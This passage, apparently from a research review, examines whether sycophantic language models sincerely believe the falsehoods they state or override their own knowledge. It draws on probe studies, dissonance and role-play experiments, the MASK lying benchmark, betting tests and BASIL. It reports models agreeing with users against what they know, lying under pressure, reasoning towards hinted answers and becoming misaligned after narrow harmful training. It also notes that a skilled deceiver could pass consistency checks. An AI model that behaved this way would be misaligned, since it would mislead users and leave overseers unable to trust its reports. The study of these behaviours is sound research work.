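For ordinary factual questions, the results suggest that models that agree with a falsehood are overriding their own judgement or are indifferent to the truth, rather than convinced. Llama-3-8B's claims differed from its answers about what it believed, Zephyr became more sycophantic but kept the pattern of attention heads that Pandey links to errors, and Llama 3.1 didn't defer more to experts. None of these findings is decisive, but they come from different methods, and a model that sincerely believed its users would probably not produce all of them.

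It is less clear how far this extends to other questions, because several of the experiments deliberately use facts that the model knows. Vennemeyer and colleagues excluded every question on which the model was unsure. This makes sense for studying override, since a model can't override knowledge it doesn't have, but it also excludes the questions on which a false belief would form most easily. People who deceive themselves usually do so about things that are open to interpretation, like Allison's daughter's schoolwork, rather than about arithmetic like 18 − 12. The experiments also didn't test a model's claims about its own work, where approval seemed most likely to change a belief.

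Most of the models are also small or old, and Pandey's results became harder to interpret as the networks got larger. Liang and colleagues trained their shop assistants on customer satisfaction alone, whereas commercial developers combine several kinds of training.

Even a clear error signal is not necessarily a belief, as Mele objected about the skin responses in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiment. Pandey's signal is a better candidate for a belief, because Gemma-2-2B uses it when it corrects people. But none of these studies shows that such a signal guides a model's other behavior while it agrees with someone, because the only behavior they examine is the model's answer or explanation.

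Davidson's account of self-deception requires a person to believe both the truth and the falsehood, so finding that a model believes the truth would not rule out self-deception. An experiment that checks only whether the model registers the error can't test whether it also believes what it says.

Most of these models answered straight away, while many current ones reason in writing first. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tried to predict from the activations of several reasoning models whether they would end up siding with a user's wrong answer. At the end of the prompt, the predictions were right only 55% to 68% of the time, not far above chance, and they improved by 8 to 18 points as the reasoning went on. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the activations predicted the outcome much better than the written text did, so the change was largely invisible to a reader, but in Falcon-H1R the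 text was the better predictor. The models' lean towards the user's answer seems to have developed during the reasoning, because if they had registered the error and settled on agreeing as soon as they read the prompt, the early predictions should have been more accurate.

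## Whether a model can talk itself into a claim

A language model produces each new token from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has written a sentence agreeing with the user, that sentence influences what it writes next. A model could therefore drift further towards a claim without more pressure from the user, which may be what happened to the reasoning models in *Sycophantic Anchors*. If so, a single conversation could produce a conviction that did not come from training.

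### Why people come round to what they have said

People sometimes adopt an opinion because they have expressed it. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a tedious task, then asked them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. People given only a small payment to praise such a task to a stranger tend to think better of it afterwards. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated version of the experiment, in which the participant spends half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

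Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions, beliefs and attitudes conflict. The participant can't take back what she said, so she relieves the discomfort by deciding that the pegs weren't so bad. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly from their behaviour, so she concludes that she must have liked the task because she said she did. This doesn't require any discomfort. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, about people who start to behave like their avatars, reports that psychologists came to accept both theories. Self-perception seems to fit cases where someone's attitude was vague to begin with, and dissonance seems to fit cases where someone's action clearly contradicts their attitude.

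Choice matters in both explanations. If the participant's employer had ordered her to praise the task, the order would explain her words, so she would have no conflict to resolve and no reason to infer that she liked the task. Self-perception is easier to imagine in a language model than dissonance, because the model has a complete record of what it has said and self-perception doesn't require discomfort.

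### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran an experiment of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. In separate conversations, they had it write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution. They then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to give its "true perceptions" instead of relying on the essay. It rated Putin on four seven-point scales for overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision.

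The ratings shifted in the direction of the essays. Lehr and colleagues report effect sizes as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Compared with the neutral essay, d was 2.16 for the favourable essay and 1.80 for the hostile one. Both are much larger than in similar experiments on people, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's shift, because 50 runs of one model are likely to vary less than 50 different people, and a smaller spread makes d larger.

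GPT-4o might just have continued in the tone of the essay. Lehr and colleagues reasoned that this would happen whether or not it had chosen what to write, so they ran 900 more conversations. In half, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the rest, they said it could choose freely between an essay for Putin and one against him, but that one of them would be more useful. The table shows GPT-4o's average ratings of Putin afterwards, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

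| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Neutral | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the neutral essay, the favourable essay raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.95 when the model had no choice and by 1.24 when it did. The hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. Choice increased the shift, but about three quarters of it occurred without choice. People's attitudes usually change little when they have no choice, so most of GPT-4o's shift is not the effect psychologists observe in people.

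Lehr and colleagues also checked whether choice had an effect only because GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when given one. They had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and the effect of choice remained after they controlled for these ratings. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, but say that it is most likely mimicking human behaviour and that their results are not evidence of consciousness or free will.

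Cummins, Elson and Hussey reject this conclusion in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025). They point out that anything that influences a model during a conversation does so through the text it processes, so the influence of that text can't be an alternative to other explanations. Models also react strongly to arbitrary changes in wording and format, and a reaction to the words "freely choose" may be another example of this.

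Cummins and colleagues repeated the first experiment three times, and in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of GPT-4o writing it. The ratings moved towards the essay's position whoever had written it. This is a problem for any explanation in which GPT-4o changed its attitudes to match its own behaviour, since its ratings also moved when it hadn't written the essay.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they never attributed sentience to GPT-4o, only mimicry of human dissonance, and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. The critics' three experiments didn't vary choice, so they left its effect unexplained. But the original prompts differed in more than choice. One gave an order, while the other described what the researchers already had and what they still needed. Repeating the comparison with many wordings would help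 show whether choice itself matters.

Other results suggest that models don't generally behave like people in dissonance experiments. Matyas and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 play participants in three classic studies, including the one with the pegs. Without special instructions, its characters never changed their attitudes. They changed them only when the researchers had the model follow the steps of a psychological theory, for instance by listing a character's beliefs and attitudes, looking for a conflict between them and choosing a way to resolve it. Even then, the researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand. Because the characters were fictional, the study doesn't show how Gemma's own ratings would have changed.

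The subject of a claim may also affect how far a model moves. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) asked four models for their views on 12 health claims. Each model wrote a counter-claim to its own view, which the researchers then presented to it as a finding from sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They measured how far the model moved towards the counter-claim, adjusted for the strength of the source and the evidence. GPT-4o scored 0.11 on clearly false claims, 0.22 on exaggerated ones and 0.25 on reasonable claims stated in absolute language. Whether Putin is a good leader is a matter of judgement, so ratings of him may have been unusually easy to move.

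### A topic that changes sides

The essay experiments measured only GPT-4o's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They took yes-or-no questions on settled matters, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and answered each one once with "Yes" and once with "No". They then fitted a probe to the activations at the answer to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones.

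Their first version of the probe failed a simple test. They told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer, and they gave two examples. The probe then tended to classify false answers to new questions as factual and true ones as non-factual. The direction had probably been tracking which answer the conversation called for, which is normally the true one, so it's unlikely that Gemma's beliefs had changed. The researchers then fitted a new direction using questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it had to separate true from false in both.

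They summarised the results for a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ is the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers as more factual overall than the true ones.

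Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed about the same. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 95% on general questions, but from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

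The chakra conversation is the clearer example of a false claim, and the researchers themselves expected the right answers about chakras to be less ambiguous. In the other conversation, they counted "No" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?", but many philosophers consider it an open question whether a model has qualia, or subjective experiences.

Gemma's readings changed similarly when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, adapting the user's messages slightly to its replies. Stories changed them much less. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and a story in which a language model named Gemma became conscious changed them only a little more. Model size also seemed to matter. The readings of the 12-billion-parameter version changed in a similar way to those of the largest version, but those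 of the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

### A changed belief or a role

On one reading, the instance of Gemma in the chakra conversation had come to believe in chakras. Its statements matched the probe's output, and it kept its general knowledge, like a person who is sensible about everything except one subject. On the other, the network was playing a character who believes in chakras, and the probe was detecting what that character would consider true. Lampinen and colleagues prefer the second reading.

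In one test, Gemma processed a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that it is conscious and the other denying it. The readings swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. Someone who holds a belief doesn't usually change sides every time the other person speaks, so this is good evidence that the readings can follow a role.

Replayed conversations had a similar effect to genuine ones, which the researchers also think fits role play. This evidence is weaker, because Gemma has no memory of a conversation apart from the transcript. Even if it treated its own past statements as evidence, it would respond to a replayed conversation as it would to a genuine one.

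One result fits the role interpretation less well. The researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user says the model has been undergoing an evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The readings moved back towards the truth, but the true answers still didn't score higher than the false ones overall. If belief in chakras had belonged only to the role, we might expect it to disappear when the model took on the role of a critic. Perhaps the earlier text was still influencing the network, or perhaps the instance had changed in a way that outlasted the role.

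It is also unclear whether Gemma uses what this probe detects. The researchers took their readings after the answer had appeared in the text, so the readings can't show what caused it. In a separate experiment, they shifted the activations in one direction just before the answer. This made Gemma say "yes" more often in a new conversation but less often after the chakra conversation.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Charles Darwin. They used a probe to compare false statements that Darwin would have accepted, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light waves, with false statements on the same topics that he would have rejected. The model played the roles convincingly, but instructions or examples in the prompt changed its internal representation of truth much less than they changed what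 it said. The role still had some effect, since the probe's scores fell less for falsehoods that the character would have believed than for the others.

These results may differ from those of Lampinen and colleagues because an instruction to play Darwin makes the pretence obvious, much as a story does. The content of the text may also matter. When Sturgeon and colleagues used examples instead of instructions, the examples gave biographical facts about an unnamed character and didn't address the disputed claims. In the chakra conversation, the model appeared to have already asserted the claims that the researchers then asked about. Apparent assertions about a topic may therefore change the readings more than a character does. An experiment could test this by varying only whether the same character had already made the claim.

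### Reasoning towards an answer already given

A model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunity to persuade itself, because it can produce arguments as well as assertions. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion by something other than the truth. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for motivated reasoning in three small models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

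Mirtaheri and Belkin gave the models multiple-choice questions with no hint, then repeated each question with a hint towards each possible answer in turn. The hint could be an expert's opinion, a label marking an option as correct, or a reply they had written in the model's name. In the last case, the user then asked the model to explain its reasoning. If the model chose the hinted answer only when it had the hint, they classed its reasoning as motivated.

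The reply in the model's own name changed the most answers, and the label changed the fewest. We would expect this if models defended what they seemed to have said. But the reply came with a request to explain the answer, which also suggests that the answer is worth defending, while the other two hints came with a more neutral instruction. Petrov and colleagues' experiment also suggests that models defend what they seem to have said. Weaker models were more likely to try to prove a false theorem when they seemed to have proposed it themselves.

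Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recognise motivated answers, using only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The probes scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on AUROC before the model had written any reasoning, where guessing scores 0.5. A narrower task was to tell whether a model that followed the hint would have given the same answer without it. On this task, the early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

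This result is compatible with *Sycophantic Anchors*, in which probes at the end of the prompt were right only 55% to 68% of the time. The two studies report different measures, but if the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% to 74%, which overlaps with that range. Together, the studies suggest that the prompt partly determines whether a model will give in and that the reasoning contributes the rest.

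The probes may also be detecting uncertainty, which is simpler than a motive. A model with no firm answer is more likely to follow a hint, so a probe that detected uncertainty could predict many of the changes in answers. Hints influenced the models less on algebra problems than on common-sense questions, which would fit this explanation. The definition of motivated reasoning is also very broad. It includes cases where a model sensibly defers to an expert, and even cases where a hint leads it from a wrong answer to the right one.

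Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to identify from the activations which option the hint had favoured. In Qwen, on one set of questions with an expert's hint, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose again to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. That might be rationalisation, but the hint was also easy to recover at the end when the model had rejected it, so recovering the hint doesn't show that the hint decided the answer.

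*Sycophantic Anchors* comes closer to finding where an argument goes wrong. The researchers studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using science questions that each model had answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts. In each conversation, the user talked about the subject for a while, often mentioning something personal, and then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and had it finish 20 times from there. The importance of sentence k is

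Imp(k) = acc(k − 1) − acc(k),

where acc(k) is the share of correct final answers when the model continues from the end of sentence k. If 16 of the 20 answers are correct before a sentence and only 5 are correct after it, its importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The researchers call a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least 0.5.

In one example, the user asked which events commonly occur where tectonic plates meet. The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, and mentioned that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village. The model at first favoured the correct answer, but in its fifth sentence it cited the destruction of the village and wrote that it was now leaning towards tidal waves. The log odds of the correct answer fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220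 to 1 in favour to 11 to 1 against.

Probes could distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that had a similar effect in favour of the correct answer. Their accuracy ranged from 74% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 85% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 50% for guessing.

"Anchor" may be too strong a word for many of these sentences. In the Llama model, the researchers found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 conversations. At least one anchor appeared in 87% of the conversations in which the model gave in, compared with 13% of the others. Conversations with any anchors had more than ten on average. By the paper's definition, an anchor lowers the accuracy by 50 points, so the accuracy must be at least 50% before each one. The model's accuracy must therefore have kept recovering and falling again, which looks more like wavering than commitment.

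The researchers suggest that a sycophantic model actively suppresses its knowledge of the correct answer, partly because probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from ordinary sentences more easily than they distinguished the equivalent sentences in correct reasoning. If they are right, this is override, because the model still has the knowledge. But the sycophantic anchors also differ in subject from their equivalents in correct reasoning. They use the word "user" ten times as often and contain fewer scientific terms. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the Llama results, because the probe did much better than a classifier that saw only the text. Even so, the probe may have been detecting attention to the user rather than suppression of a fact.

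### Biased reasoning or more of the same text

Mele's conditions for self-deception require a motive that biases how someone treats the evidence and a false belief that results. The tsunami example meets more of these conditions than anything in the essay or chakra experiments. The model's answer was false, though it could usually answer correctly when nobody had suggested otherwise, and it treated the fate of the grandmother's village as a reason to favour one answer. The sentence about the village also made the wrong answer much more likely.

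Not all sycophantic anchors are like this. A language model sorted those from the Llama model into six groups. In about 41%, Llama had constructed a plausible but incorrect argument, and in another 7% it had misapplied a real scientific idea. These two groups are the best candidates for biased treatment of evidence. In 22%, Llama had treated the user's suggestion as a constraint, which doesn't require any view about whether the suggestion was true. In 6%, it had put supporting the user ahead of being right.

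Even a biased argument may not have a motive behind it. A user's story about a tsunami makes tidal waves prominent, and a model might give too much weight to whatever is prominent. That would resemble people's mistake about how many words begin with "r", which Mele doesn't count as motivated. To distinguish prominence from motive, researchers could have the user mention the tsunami but suggest a different wrong answer. If the model still leaned towards tidal waves, prominence would be the likely cause. If it followed the user, its bias would depend on what the user wanted to hear.

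Biased treatment of evidence is harder to find in the essay experiments. GPT-4o's rating moved towards an essay that somebody else had written, so it may just have continued in the same tone. It may also have taken the essay's arguments seriously and neglected opposing ones, as someone might after reading a single newspaper article. Only the second would involve a change of view, and the ratings are consistent with both. Mele's first condition is also hard to apply to an opinion about a politician. If GPT-4o had initially rated Putin too highly, a hostile essay would have made its rating more accurate.

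The chakra conversation involves false claims, but the model learned nothing new about chakras that it could have misinterpreted. It processed a transcript in which it already seemed to accept those claims. A person who trusts an old diary, as Mele's forgetful prankster Ike does, can acquire a false belief without weighing the evidence badly. But Ike had set out to deceive his later self, whereas researchers supplied the transcript in the replayed conversations.

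### When the conversation ends

A conversation doesn't change a network's weights, so a new conversation normally starts with no trace of earlier ones. Lehr and colleagues turned off ChatGPT's memory feature to ensure this, and they asked for ratings straight after the essay, so their experiment can't show whether the change would have lasted through an hour of talk about something else, or into another conversation. If the believer is an instance, its belief only has to last as long as the conversation, but Gemma's readings reversed within a single turn when the other side of an argument spoke. Allison, by contrast, would keep believing that her daughter was fine through months of letters from the school.

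A model could carry a view over by saving it as a note, as a language agent copying Ike would. The instance that read the note would be in much the same position as Gemma with a replayed transcript.

Training could make the change more permanent, but Sturgeon and colleagues found little internal change when they trained Llama to imitate 300 in-character answers. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the probe's reading for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. When someone challenged those beliefs, the model kept asserting them 14% of the time.

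They then tried a more thorough method, in which they wrote a short description of each character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted the description over its own out-of-character answers, and trained it further on self-descriptions in the character's voice. The model now defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, but its internal representation of truth changed much less, with the probe's reading rising by only 0.12. The model was also still prompted to play the character, so the experiment doesn't show that the beliefs would have survived without the role.

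A third method used emergent misalignment instead of a historical character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. After such training, the probe's reading for falsehoods about historical evils, including denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. Across all the subjects Sturgeon and colleagues tested, the model defended false statements 56% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time.

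## What the available measures show and where they fail

Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in two ways and got different results. After their more thorough training, Llama usually defended its character's false beliefs, which looks like conviction, but their probe registered little change. To choose between such results, we need to know what each measure responds to and what it would show if a model sincerely held a false belief.

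### The same question with and without pressure

One way to detect when a model's answer contradicts its beliefs is to ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in a context that encourages lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 scenarios. Each pairs a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance in a press statement.

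The researchers also asked each model about the fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers conflicted, they recorded that the model had no belief. Otherwise they treated the neutral answer as the model's belief, and counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. They compared the belief with the truth separately, so a model could score as honest but inaccurate.

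The MASK benchmark tested 30 models, all now superseded. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power answered neutral questions more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). An ordinary quiz would have missed this because it can't separate what a model knows from what it is willing to say. The automatic verdicts were fairly reliable, agreeing with human labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time. When GPT-4o was asked, out of role, whether it had lied in its earlier answers, its account matched the verdict in 83.6% of cases.

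That makes MASK a good test for override, but it classifies some sincere falsehoods as lies. Suppose a model writes in a tourist brochure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. MASK compares this with a fresh instance's answer to a neutral question. If the model learned the false claim in training, the fresh instance will also answer "Sydney", and MASK will correctly classify the model as honest but wrong. If the model came to believe the claim only while working on the brochure, the fresh instance will answer "Canberra", and MASK will record a lie even though the instance that wrote the brochure was sincere. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by excluding prompts that claim to present new evidence.

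That precaution may not be enough. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers at Google DeepMind told the company's model Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. They then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself. If they are right, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was sincere, and a comparison with its answer in a fresh conversation would misclassify it as a lie.

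The researchers found nearly the reverse with MASK's own prompts. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether the classified documents in a secure facility are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. The reply reads like fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't lying. When the researchers told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models nearly always stopped playing the character. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have prompted that answer.

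Another weakness of the President scenario is that it assumes the model believes whatever the prompt states. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains in its summary of MASK that scenarios of this type include no neutral questions, because the prompt supplies the facts.

### What a bet can show

Economists often prefer to have people bet on a claim rather than ask whether they believe it. This works because we know roughly what people want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing two helps you infer the third. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. We are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, so a bet it makes could be evidence about either.

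Herrmann and Levinstein rejected bets and scoring rules partly for this reason. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising money makes a difference. The study gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, and in some conditions offered payment for each correct answer. The offers had no detectable effect. The models solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles under a neutral prompt, so there was room for improvement, but they may already have been doing their best. Even if offering money can't make a model better at Sudoku, it might still change how honestly the model reports something.

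Other experiments suggest that a stated reward can change what a model reports. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) offered OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B praise either for hedging when uncertain or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 13% to 17% of answers when offered praise for hedging and in 4% when offered praise for confidence. Its accuracy was the same under both offers at a medium level of reasoning and differed by only three answers out of 24 at a high level. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026) had small models read a position from a picture of a scale, with a payoff stated in the prompt. The payoff shifted the reports of one model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, by more than its misreadings could explain. A model may therefore treat a payoff as a hint about which answer the user wants, which would defeat the purpose of rewarding honesty.

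A proper scoring rule gives honest answers the highest expected score, so it should avoid that problem if the model responds to it as a person would. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for medical probabilities, then asked again after telling them that such a rule would determine their score. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, while those of Llama 4 Scout changed considerably more. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may have been reporting honestly from the start or may have ignored the rule.

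Bets can still be another useful way to ask how confident a model is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models bet a fictional currency in forecasts based on 100 maths and logic questions. Bets of at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and bets of under 1,000 coins about 74%. The game did not significantly improve the forecasts, so the coins seem to have worked as a scale for expressing confidence, not as an incentive.

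Betting tests also require the model to understand betting. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o was asked for fair odds on its own answers and gave 1:1 in 81% of cases. Taken literally, this means it usually thought its answers had a 50% chance of being right, but the paper attributes the result to GPT-4o misunderstanding the question.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. A model should bet against an event if it thinks the event is less likely than the market does. No model bet in line with its stated probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side. Each model mostly chose the same side under two different payoff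 rules, so the bets weren't random.

The stated probabilities could still have been the models' beliefs, because the betting prompt included the market's own probability and described the market as fair. Suppose a model has put an event at 40% and then learns that the market puts it at 60%. If it trusts the market completely, it should now believe 60%, and it has no reason to prefer either side of the bet. We couldn't then infer from its choice what it believed before.

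Newer models are more consistent, at least on neutral questions. Smolin and Wilder could predict the most capable models' bets from a single inferred degree of belief. Yet *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models tended to follow their own preferences instead of the user's. A model told that missing a sick patient is only twice as bad as a false alarm might act as if it were ten times as bad. Anyone who assumed the model was following the stated ratio would then overestimate the probability it assigned to the disease.

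### Whether the numbers fit each other and the decisions

A model's stated probabilities can conflict with each other even before anyone asks it for a decision. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election at 50%, and in a separate conversation put the chance that someone other than a Democrat would win at 55%. These probabilities add up to 105%, so they can't both belong to one coherent view of the election.

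Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such conflicts by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee. They asked 15 models about future stock returns. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges of returns, and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The parts add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each part and sold a third of a unit of the whole would gain

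(0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the stock did. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, and adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold.

This measure doesn't require an answer key, so it is useful when nobody knows the truth. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherent answers need not be true beliefs. In their example, a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. A model could also pass easily whether it believed its answers or was lying consistently.

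Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models stated with the decisions they made. They used four diagnostic problems, including heart disease and fever in children, and sampled 200 cases for each. They asked a model for the probability that the patient had the condition, and in a separate conversation had it diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Their two tests should hold for any reasonably consistent set of preferences, so they didn't need to know how bad the model thought each kind of mistake was.

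One test is whether a model's diagnoses carry information about patients that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If that probability captured all the information in the diagnoses, about 30% of each group should turn out to be ill. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60, the 30% figure was right overall, but the diagnoses contain information it left out. The other test is whether the model diagnoses illness more often as its stated probability rises.

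All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the test of completeness. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by around 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the test of direction, nine combinations clearly passed, six had uncertain results and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues say that an agent whose decisions contain information missing from its stated probabilities must "know more than they say", but this need not mean that the agent is hiding anything. The probability and the decision came from separate conversations, and each may be a noisy reading of the same patient record. Two noisy readings together can predict an outcome better than one, so the decision can add information to the probability.

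The tests would reveal more about a model that said one thing to please someone and acted on a different belief. If it told a worried user that an illness was very unlikely but kept choosing treatment for the patients who had it, the test of completeness would detect the mismatch. However, Yamin and colleagues did not put the models under this kind of pressure, and they note that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass. A sincerely mistaken model could also pass, because its stated estimate and its decisions would come from the same false belief.

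### When a user's opinion is evidence

Moving towards a user's view is sometimes the right response. Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation will end in a deal at 40%, and the user, who is one of the negotiators, says they expect a deal. If negotiators say this before 80% of successful negotiations and 30% of unsuccessful ones, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32/0.50 = 0.64.

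A model that moves from 40% to 64% has learned something from the user, but if it moves to 80%, that learning doesn't explain the other 16 points.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) look for this excess by changing who holds the opinion. They ask a model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named third party, and then with the same opinion from the user. If both opinions are equally good evidence, they should have the same effect, and any extra movement towards the user's opinion is sycophancy. They measure the excess in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model in the example went to 64% for a third party but 80% for the user, the excess would be 1.39 − 0.58 = 0.81.

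The tests covered forecasting how conversations would end, judging whether actions were moral and judging what was acceptable in different cultures. Every reported model shifted further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. The difference in log-odds was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%, but only 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise it to 52%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.40 for the user's opinion, but also by 0.32 for a third party's. Without the third-party comparison, the whole 0.40 would have looked like sycophancy.

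The control is imperfect because a user who describes their own negotiation may know more about it than a stranger with an opinion, so some of the excess could be reasonable. Reducing the excess also doesn't necessarily make a model more independent. After Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to update more consistently, the excess fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

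They also checked whether sycophancy makes a model's reasoning worse by its own standards. They asked for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of some piece of evidence E if X was true and if it was false, and the probability of X given E. Bayes' rule calculates the last of these from the others:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)(1 − P(X))].

The model's error is the gap between this and the probability it states. The baseline was poor, with an average error of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 before anyone had offered an opinion. When a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, the user's opinion often happened to push it closer to the right number. The formula also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a justified response to that opinion can count as an error.

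BASIL's main limitation for telling conviction from override is that it uses only the probabilities a model states. Atwell and colleagues call changes in these probabilities "belief shifts", but a model that says 80% because the user has persuaded it gets the same score as one that says 80% to humour the user.

### Probes trained on true and false sentences

Researchers have looked inside networks partly because a model's output can't settle whether it sincerely holds a belief. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small classifier on the activations of models as they processed true and false sentences. The sentences covered six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the classifier on five and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about one subject. It was right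 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model. Despite the paper's title, the models in this test weren't lying, since they were mostly processing sentences someone else had written.

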